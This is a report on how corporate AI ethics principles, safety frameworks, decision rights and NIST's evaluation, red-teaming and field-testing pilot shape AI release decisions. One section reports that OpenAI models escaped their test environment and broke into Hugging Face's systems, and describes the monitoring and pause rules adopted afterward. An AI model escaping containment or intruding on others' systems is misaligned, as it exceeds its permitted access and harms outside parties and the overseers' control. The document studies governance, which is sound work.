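# How executive decisions shape AI safety testing and release in large technology companies

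## What do AI ethics principles commit a company to?

A company's AI ethics principles are a published statement of the values its AI work should respect, such as safety, fairness and accountability. Microsoft adopted its principles in 2016, Google in 2018 and Meta in 2021, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies on their effects on people and the environment. Dozens of other technology companies have followed.

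Executives at these companies also decide how much safety testing a new system gets. Safety testing here means any check, before or after release, for harm the system could cause. Executives make the release decision too, which is whether to release, delay, restrict or cancel a system. An ethics principle protects the public only to the extent that it changes these decisions.

### Microsoft's values and Google's refusals

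Microsoft names six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Meta's "five pillars" cover nearly the same topics. Neither list includes a way to measure whether a product meets the principles, so two Microsoft engineers could both accept "reliability and safety" and still disagree about whether a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a thousand is ready for customers. Radical Compliance's *Stating Your Ethical AI Principles*, a commentary for corporate compliance officers, treats such lists as a statement of how senior leaders want the business run, and traces most of the values to legal risks that companies already faced, such as discrimination suits and privacy enforcement. It adds that publishing principles creates another risk, because if a company doesn't follow them, the US Securities and Exchange Commission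 could sue it for misleading investors, or the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for misleading customers.

Google's 2018 principles included firmer commitments, in a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025) recounts that Google published the section after an employee revolt over Project Maven, a US defence project that used AI to identify military targets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of Google, counts four refusals: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The surveillance clause covered only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Even so, an outsider could check a contract against a refusal of this kind, which is not possible with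 a principle such as inclusiveness.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole section. The new text, quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the work with user goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". International law, which the 2018 text used to rule out a class of applications, became one of several things that oversight should take into account, and Google judges how much oversight is appropriate. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, explained the change by saying that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025)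 called the change a broken promise and the new language vague. The commitment was voluntary, and the company's leaders were free to withdraw it.

### From principle to release

Suppose a large company whose principles include "reliability and safety" builds a chatbot that plans meals. Several steps have to happen before that principle affects the meals the chatbot suggests to customers.

Someone first has to write an internal standard, a requirement that staff can check. It might forbid the chatbot to suggest a recipe containing any ingredient that the user has said she cannot eat. The standard defines failure, and without that definition staff cannot judge later results as good or bad. A good standard covers both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, counts both as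 failures, so a chatbot that refused every request for a recipe would fail too.

Staff then carry out a risk review, asking who will use the system, what could go wrong and whether the company should build it at all. The German software company SAP requires an ethics assessment for every AI project, and its reviewers have considered about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). A review can stop a project because of its purpose, whereas a system built for a harmful purpose could still pass a performance test.

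Evaluation then measures the system on a fixed set of tasks. In NIST's version, which it calls model testing, the chatbot receives prepared prompts requesting a Fourth of July meal of hamburgers and hot dogs, then the same meal for someone with a nut allergy, then for someone with coeliac disease. Because the prompts stay the same, engineers can rerun them after every change and compare versions. But reusing the same prompts is also a weakness. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that standard test sets are static and leave people out, and that a model's training data may have included the test material, which inflates its score.

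In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. NIST's red-teamers had instructions to "break" the meal planner by getting it to recommend allergenic ingredients. Red-teaming reveals conditions under which safeguards fail, including ones nobody thought to script, but not how often ordinary users will meet those conditions. The term also covers very different exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming, and warned that using it as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater". A company's announcement that it red-teamed a product therefore means little unless the company also says who attacked the product, with what resources, and what changed as a result.

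Field testing tries a system on a limited scale, with real users or in real conditions, before full release. Testers use the system for ordinary tasks, such as planning a meal, and don't try to break it. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out the questions for this kind of test, which cover how often people meet helpful or harmful information in regular use, how they perceive it, whether exposure differs between demographic groups, and what people intend to do next. NIST therefore asks testers how likely they are to prepare the meal the system recommended. A red-teamer who has tricked a chatbot into adding peanuts to a recipe knows they are there, but an ordinary user may not notice and may cook the meal.

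A field test can itself do harm because real people use the system being tested. NIST reduces this risk by seeking human-subjects approval before it enrols anyone and by using harmless stand-ins. For example, its testers try to learn about a television series without spoilers, as a proxy for testing whether a system protects private or dangerous information. A company that gives an unfinished meal planner to a thousand customers with allergies has no such stand-in, and someone may fall ill if the system fails. Whoever approves such a test is making a small release decision, which is partly why Microsoft's test of a chatbot in India became contentious.

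The company then decides whether to release the chatbot fully. If it keeps a record of this decision, the record shows who accepted which known risks, though the decision itself adds no knowledge about the chatbot. Many companies divide the decision through staged release, giving the system to progressively larger groups and deciding at each step whether to continue.

Monitoring continues after launch and can detect harms that are too rare to appear in a small test or that build up slowly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) highlights behaviours that "surface only through sustained real-world interaction". Customers are already exposed to these harms by the time monitoring detects them. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues add that incident reports usually lack detail about how a harm arose and whom it affected, and that companies rarely release their own monitoring data to researchers.

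### Do the tests give different answers?

A company could run only the cheapest of evaluation, red-teaming and field testing if the three always agreed. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that compared them. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, and NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run up to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the output is invalid or unreliable for its purpose.

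| Task of the application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television information without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another because the tasks differ, but each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. NIST's overall score for each application equals the worst of its three scores. If that pattern held, the television chatbot would have scored 3.55 instead of 4.29 without the field test.

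In the questionnaires behind these figures, field testers of the television chatbot reported no spoilers but rated it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. This suggests that it avoided spoilers by giving little useful information, which is a fault but hardly a dangerous one. The meal planner results are more worrying. Field testers' own answers gave a risk score of 2.03, while trained annotators who read field-test conversations gave 3.56. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures do not prove that users overlooked errors, but they are what one would expect if users had. The pilot was small, and NIST is still working out how to express the uncertainty in its scores, so although the scores are good evidence that the tests can diverge, they do not reliably show by how much.

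### Where executives can change the outcome

An executive can alter what happens to the meal planner at five points without touching a word of the principles.

The first is the launch date. A company can run scripted prompts overnight, but for a field test it has to recruit people, get approval and allow time for them to use the product. An early date is therefore likely to reduce field testing the most.

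The budget matters because people do much of the work. In NIST's pilot, which was much smaller than the full programme NIST planned, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. Microsoft similarly tells its customers in *Design a system for AI governance* that a governance system is more likely to create real change if it has funds, staff, authority and a line to the board of directors.

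Someone inside the company must also set the pass mark, the score at which the company treats a result as acceptable, because NIST sets no thresholds. With a maximum permitted risk of 4, the television chatbot described earlier passes evaluation and red-teaming but fails the field test. Raising the maximum to 5 lets it pass every test without any change to its code.

An exception is permission to skip a required step or to proceed after failing one. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, SAP's ethics policy covers every AI system the company develops or deploys, including partners' systems, with no major exceptions. If a policy allows exceptions, the pressure to grant one will probably be greatest for the product with the most money at stake.

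Final approval of a release depends on decision rights, the rules on who may make, advise on, block or reverse a decision. These rules determine whether a safety team's objection stops a release or the release goes ahead anyway. SAP makes its Executive Board accountable for the effects of its AI. Safety frameworks, the written policies under which some developers test for dangerous capabilities, assign authority in different ways.

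All five can increase caution as well as reduce it. An executive can postpone a launch, pay for a longer field test or reject a system that met every requirement.

### How many companies go beyond principles?

The World Benchmarking Alliance checks what 200 of the most influential technology companies disclose. World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) gives these counts:

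| Companies, out of 200, that | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| have AI ethics principles | 52 | 71 |
| have an ethics committee or similar governance structure | 19 | 41 |
| disclose how they apply their principles | 8 | 29 |
| carry out human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 |

A human rights impact assessment is a study of whose rights a system could affect and how. Microsoft met all of the criteria in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had principles and a committee but no human rights impact assessment, and Amazon had only principles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, two of the leading specialist developers, is among the 71 companies.

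The newest edition, World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* (January 2026), reports that 77 companies have public principles, 24 explain their internal governance, and none shows proof of a comprehensive impact assessment. The last figure fell from 16 to zero after the alliance tightened its criteria, so the drop does not mean that 16 companies abandoned their assessments. The alliance says that only a Microsoft-commissioned assessment of technology licensed to law enforcement comes close to meeting the new criteria. It also now asks whether companies explain their governance structure, where it previously asked whether they had one.

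These counts measure what companies disclose. A company may assess its systems thoroughly and publish nothing, or convene a committee that never stops anything. The alliance warns that some structures may exist "only on paper". The counts also do not cover red-teaming or field testing. They do show that far more companies publish values than publish evidence of acting on them. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a study of almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, also found that AI adoption was accelerating while disclosure and governance lagged.

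### Decoupling

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation for such gaps. They argued that an organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency. Investors, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain policies and offices, so it adopts them. Some of these fit badly with the daily work or would be expensive to follow. The organisation then keeps the formal policies but lets them have little effect on what it does, which is known as decoupling. Its managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the mismatch.

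The theory predicts that easy, visible commitments will spread quickly under outside pressure while more demanding checks lag behind. The record fits this prediction fairly well. From 2022, a coalition of investors convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance pressed 44 companies to publish principles, and 19 published them for the first time within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. The alliance notes that principles are widely seen as a "safe" disclosure.

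Delay could also explain why many companies publish AI ethics principles without disclosing how they apply them, since companies write principles first and build procedures later. Among companies with principles, the share that disclosed how they applied them rose from 15% in 2023 to 41% in 2024. If principles were to remain separate from practice, the gap between them should not shrink so fast, unless the disclosures are themselves only for show.

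Principles and practice can also diverge without insincerity. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, and found gaps even though nearly everyone in that field shares the ethical aim. Interviewees' professions and institutions shaped which concerns they recognised as ethical problems, and some concerns they did recognise were narrowed or deferred. The finding suggests that not every gap is hypocrisy, but it applies only partly to large technology companies, where Do-Ngoc and Carmel accept that commercial incentives, pressure on staff not to speak up, or weak authority may plausibly explain the divergence. To tell which explanation holds in a given company, one would need to know what its executives did when testers brought them a bad result shortly before a launch.

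## Who inside the company can approve or stop a release?

At most large AI developers, senior executives give the final approval for a risky release, and the specialists who test the system advise them. Companies describe these roles in their safety frameworks.

The frameworks cover only extreme dangers. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A meal planner that recommends peanuts to an allergic customer falls far below that threshold, as do most of the faults a field test is likely to find. Companies handle such faults through ordinary product reviews, and they publish less about those.

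### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. It defines two levels of dangerous capability in each area. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while one with "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented route.

Before a release, staff run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached one of these levels. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as expert red-teaming. Reaching the preset score doesn't settle the question, because the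 group also considers other evidence, including how reliable the test was.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report. This describes how the model could cause severe harm, what protections the company plans, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

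The decision then belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person can accept the remaining risk and release the model against the group's advice, or decide without consulting the group. OpenAI says this explicitly and adds that the group cannot "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair and sets the budget for safety work. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports about it, and the board itself can reverse it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release too.

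OpenAI promises not to deploy a High-capability model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive makes the final judgment about what is sufficient. OpenAI requires a target for each safeguard but chooses the targets case by case. If red-teamers got past a model's refusals in 2% of attempts, an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether that was a pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the structure more sensible than in the previous version, but similarly argues that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment".

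The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The advisory group also recommends changes to the framework itself, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to adopt them.

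In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new AI laws in California and the European Union. It defines severe harm much more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also states the release rule more firmly: if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections. However, it refers readers to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach, for the details of who decides.

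### What OpenAI has added since the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced stricter isolation of models during training and closer monitoring of what they do.

One of the new rules comes close to an automatic stop for training and internal testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The August announcement did not change who approves a release, so doubts about a release still go to the chief executive, who may accept the risk.

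OpenAI also said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates back to 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, and described the safeguards it considered necessary. OpenAI was thus deciding what the Critical level required when it already had a model that had to meet those requirements. Its executives could see what they stood to lose under a strict standard, a pressure that rules written in advance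 are supposed to avoid.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI called its guidelines early and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

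OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes one safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work and another before the public can use it. The review before internal use is a meaningful addition because a model can do damage inside a company, as the July incident showed. The advisory group's role is less clear. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every release within the framework's scope, but in November OpenAI wrote only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

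The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Decision rights at the other companies

The table compares OpenAI's rules with the 2025 frameworks of six other developers. Companies revise these documents often, so a row may be out of date. The Responsible Scaling Officer in Anthropic's row is the executive in charge of carrying out its framework. The safety case in Google DeepMind's row is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

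| Company and date of framework | Who assesses and advises | Who decides | Does a failed test block release automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Testing staff assess; the Safety Advisory Group advises | Chief executive or delegate | No, it leads to a review |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Testing staff assess; internal and outside experts comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, it triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards, which the two officers judge |
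| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff test the model and prepare a safety case | An internal governance body | No, the governance body judges the safety case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff assess the model and recommend a decision | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No, the executives judge the safeguards and the remaining risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | A "high" risk rating rules out release, but people assign the rating |
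| Amazon, February 2025 | The evaluation team reports to senior leaders | Senior leaders | Release waits until senior leaders approve the safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | Staff compare test scores with numerical limits | No named decision-maker | Closest to automatic, because some limits serve as conditions for release |

Most of these companies have little need for a formal exception procedure, because the people who decide on a release also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and they can make an exception by judging generously. Only a requirement that someone else can check, such as xAI's numerical limits, would force them to admit they were departing from the rules. But a numerical limit is unreliable if the test behind it is poor, and a company can set the limit so loosely that nearly any model passes.

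Microsoft (2023) told the British government how it reviewed ordinary products as well as frontier models. It said that a joint board with OpenAI reviewed a model first, and that Microsoft reviewed it again once it was part of a product. The second review matters because a model that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another. Hard questions went to a Responsible AI Council, chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who was also the executive vice president for AI. Microsoft was also arranging for a red team independent of the product groups to test every high-risk generative AI product.

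### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and not to resume until the safeguards were adequate. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy instead relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

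Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. It also argued that a company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined government.

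The competitive argument is reasonable if a pause would leave the field to less careful rivals, but every developer can make it at once, and each can believe that it is the careful one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let their standards weaken together. OpenAI's clause on rivals carries the same danger, though the company must stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far its standards can fall.

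The change also affects the balance of power inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, an employee who wanted a pause had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now that employee must also persuade the company's leaders that Anthropic is far enough ahead to pause. Commercial executives may know much more about that question than safety staff, who have no special expertise in it. But a company is more likely to keep a promise it considers realistic, and regular risk reports may give outsiders more to examine than a pledge that Anthropic had never had to honour.

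### Formal and real authority

A chief executive with the right to decide may still do whatever her advisers recommend. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often goes to whoever has the information.

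"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a superior and a subordinate who each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and both can raise their chances by working harder. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his recommendation, as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although he has no right to decide.

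Suppose an executive studies one launch in five closely enough to judge it herself, while her safety team fully understands four in five. The team then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of launches, because its advice determines the decision even though its role is only to advise.

In the model, the team also works less hard when the executive investigates more, because finding the answer helps the team only if she doesn't overrule it. Suppose the team values getting its way at 1, and effort *e* gives it a success rate of *e* but reduces its payoff by *e*²/2. Its best choice is then *e* = 1 − *E*, where *E* is the share of launches the executive studies. If she goes from studying a fifth of launches to studying half, the team's success rate falls from 80% to 50%, and its real authority from 64% to 25%. The chance that nobody understands a given launch rises from 16% to 25%. These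 numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an executive who takes a closer interest in safety could leave the company knowing less.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither party knows enough, but once a company has announced a launch date, the product will probably go out unless somebody stops it. A safety team that is still unsure then has little influence, because uncertainty is a weak reason to cancel a launch. Aghion and Tirole found that urgency and an overloaded superior both tend to increase a subordinate's real authority. At a technology company, that subordinate may be the head of the product, who has a sales forecast, rather than the safety team, whose field test is half finished.

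The model also assumes that the executive and her advisers want roughly the same thing. If she thinks the safety team always exaggerates, she will discount its warnings. She is most likely to do this when a delay would be expensive, so a team that can only advise may have the least influence over the launches where the company has the most at stake.

### Who writes the summary

Most chief executives will not read hundreds of pages of test results, so whoever summarises them also has some authority. That person's choice of which score to present can decide whether a product is released, perhaps without their realising it. The television chatbot in NIST's pilot got risk scores of 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 in its three tests. If the company allows a maximum of 4, the executive will approve the release if the summary gives the average, 3.38, but will have to hold the product back if it gives the worst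 score, as NIST does.

Before information reaches OpenAI's chief executive, staff compile the Capabilities Report, the Safety Advisory Group interprets it, and the group's chair makes any final decision the group needs. Any of them can leave out a doubt that a tester thought important. As a check, employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, so a tester who sees that a serious finding is missing can raise a concern.

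This is also why the dispute over the preparedness team matters. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI could have weakened the people who supply the information without changing who has the right to make decisions under its framework. If OpenAI is right that the team remains, it is more useful to ask how many people the team has and whether its findings reach the chief executive intact.

A safety team's real authority also lasts only as long as the chief executive allows it. A chief executive who usually follows the team's advice can ignore it on the day of an important launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive could also appoint different advisers when the current ones' terms end.

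### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and transparency.

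| What the criteria cover | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last column is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of the 12 on every criterion. The gap between that company and the median is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to do some of the risk analysis that frontier AI may require. If so, weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk analysis, because companies can appoint a risk officer or bring in internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough.

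Few companies had a dedicated risk executive or internal audit on paper. The median score for having such an executive was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

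Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. These scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped the company's promise to pause.

Like the World Benchmarking Alliance's counts, the scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct. A company would score badly if its chief executive always listened to a respected safety team but it had never written this down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, that scoring required judgment, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a safety team that wants to stop a launch is in a stronger position if it can point to a written rule.

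In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including US medical-device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and judged that AI developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Rost made the ratings alone and presents the patterns in them as hypotheses for others to test.

### One accountable executive or a separate veto?

One argument for leaving the decision to one executive is speed, because a chief executive can approve or stop a release without waiting for a committee to agree. This matters when a danger appears suddenly, and OpenAI's framework includes a fast track for that situation. An advisory group that could delay a decision indefinitely might also gain an unintended veto, which is presumably why OpenAI ruled out a filibuster.

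Having one named executive approve a release also makes responsibility clear. If the product hurts people, she has to explain what she knew and why she went ahead, whereas members of a committee can blame each other. An executive can also weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, while a safety team has little reason to think about the patients or students who would have used a product that never came out.

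The main argument for a separate veto is that the same executive usually answers for revenue and the launch date. She may want the product to be safe and still read an ambiguous test result as reassuring. Stelling and colleagues note that in other high-risk industries, independent oversight helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a team with formal authority also has more reason to investigate, because no one can overrule its findings. The executive would then get better information even about the launches the team approves.

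A veto also has drawbacks. Its holder will be blamed for a harmful release and get little credit for a useful one, so she may block too much. Executives may respond by telling her less, or by giving the job to someone agreeable. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to requiring a second person's approval, because both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make the decision. But the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so he was not a detached outsider.

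Neither the framework scores nor the economic model can show whether companies with a veto release fewer harmful products. Without that evidence, the strongest consideration is probably whether the company can undo a mistake. It can switch off a faulty meal planner within hours, so a single executive who acts quickly may be the best person to decide. But if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. A few weeks' delay does much less harm than an error of that kind, so a separate veto seems most worthwhile for releases that can't be reversed.

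## What does leadership support change for the people who do safety work?

Few of the people who test AI products can block a release. What they get done depends heavily on the staff, time and backing their leaders give them. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed these people since 2019, usually in studies of responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Much of this research concerns ordinary products, such as recommendation systems and chatbots. The companies' safety frameworks don't cover the everyday faults of these products.

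### What 161 studies have in common

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build, test or manage AI products in companies. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. All nine reviewers have contributed similar studies to the field they are assessing, and five work at Microsoft Research.

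In the earlier studies, a fairness test (a check on whether a system works worse for some groups of people than for others) usually happened because one employee pushed for it or because of a public scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe real improvement, with standing procedures for these tests and specialists who run them. At some companies, documenting test results now counts towards employees' performance targets.

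More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give safety work lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe understaffed teams and say product teams set deadlines that leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders often resist people who argue for safety work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees avoid the field for these reasons, and others burn out.

Deng and colleagues report that companies mostly involve users late, after settling a product's main features, and that leaders are often reluctant to show experimental features to outsiders without a clear process for managing the risk. That caution is sensible, but staff also say they don't know which approvals or safeguards a field test would need. An executive who supports field testing therefore has to get someone to write the procedure, or the tests may never start.

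The figure of 120 counts studies that mention the problem, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Most of those studies rely on a couple of dozen volunteers, who may be more frustrated than their colleagues or more interested in ethics. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature is therefore much better evidence of what practitioners experience than of how their products turned out. Still, a few bad employers are unlikely to explain a complaint that so many research teams have heard over six years.

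### Persuasion without authority

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In late 2019, 11 of them were doing responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and more than half of the 26 worked on their projects alone.

People who do safety work said their employers tended to act only after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators, and that nobody was sure whose job the work was. Companies also measured success in clicks, new customers and revenue, which don't capture the harm that staff prevent. Conditions were better where companies had built reviews into product development, recognised the work in job descriptions and given staff a way to take problems to management.

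In several cases, company leaders created a full-time team only after employees, working as unpaid volunteers, had gathered evidence about possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company should organise itself. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising, and none was reporting on a veto that a company had tried.

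By 2022 more companies employed specialists, but the jobs did not come with authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. They approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may miss some of the most sensitive cases.

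The specialists said their colleagues were usually friendly. But product managers, who coordinate a product's engineers and designers, controlled the money and the schedule. A specialist who needed a new dataset because the old one was biased often had to persuade a product manager to pay for it. She also had to ask engineers for help, but not too often, because she depended on their goodwill.

That goodwill tended to run out near a launch. Product teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Specialists had better experiences when they joined during the design stage, but their companies rarely required it.

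Performance targets also made safety work harder. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. The company had in effect put the burden of proof on the people raising the concern, and without proof it carried on as before.

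Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships on which specialists relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

One director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product, that his company already reviewed launches, and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. His point about capacity is fair. However, academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so its launch reviews had evidently missed problems or let them through.

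Safety staff who can rely only on persuasion take a personal risk when they raise a problem. One specialist left his employer partly because he expected to find a fault just before a launch and have no protection if he spoke up.

### How safety teams gain influence, and what they give up

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of these companies had mature procedures. A review before release might start as optional, with ethics staff chasing product teams to take part, and become compulsory once leaders backed it. Senior leaders at some companies read the review documents closely and asked whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

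An applied scientist at a company with clear guidelines and a formal release process said the company brought its ethics team into a major launch three months before the product was due to ship. The team was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had made time for a test but had already decided to release the product.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement seldom interferes with a product team's plans, whereas a fix may remove a feature or delay the launch. Sometimes staff could not even measure properly. One team had no access to a version of the product that matched what customers would use, so it had to write its own programs to collect the product's outputs.

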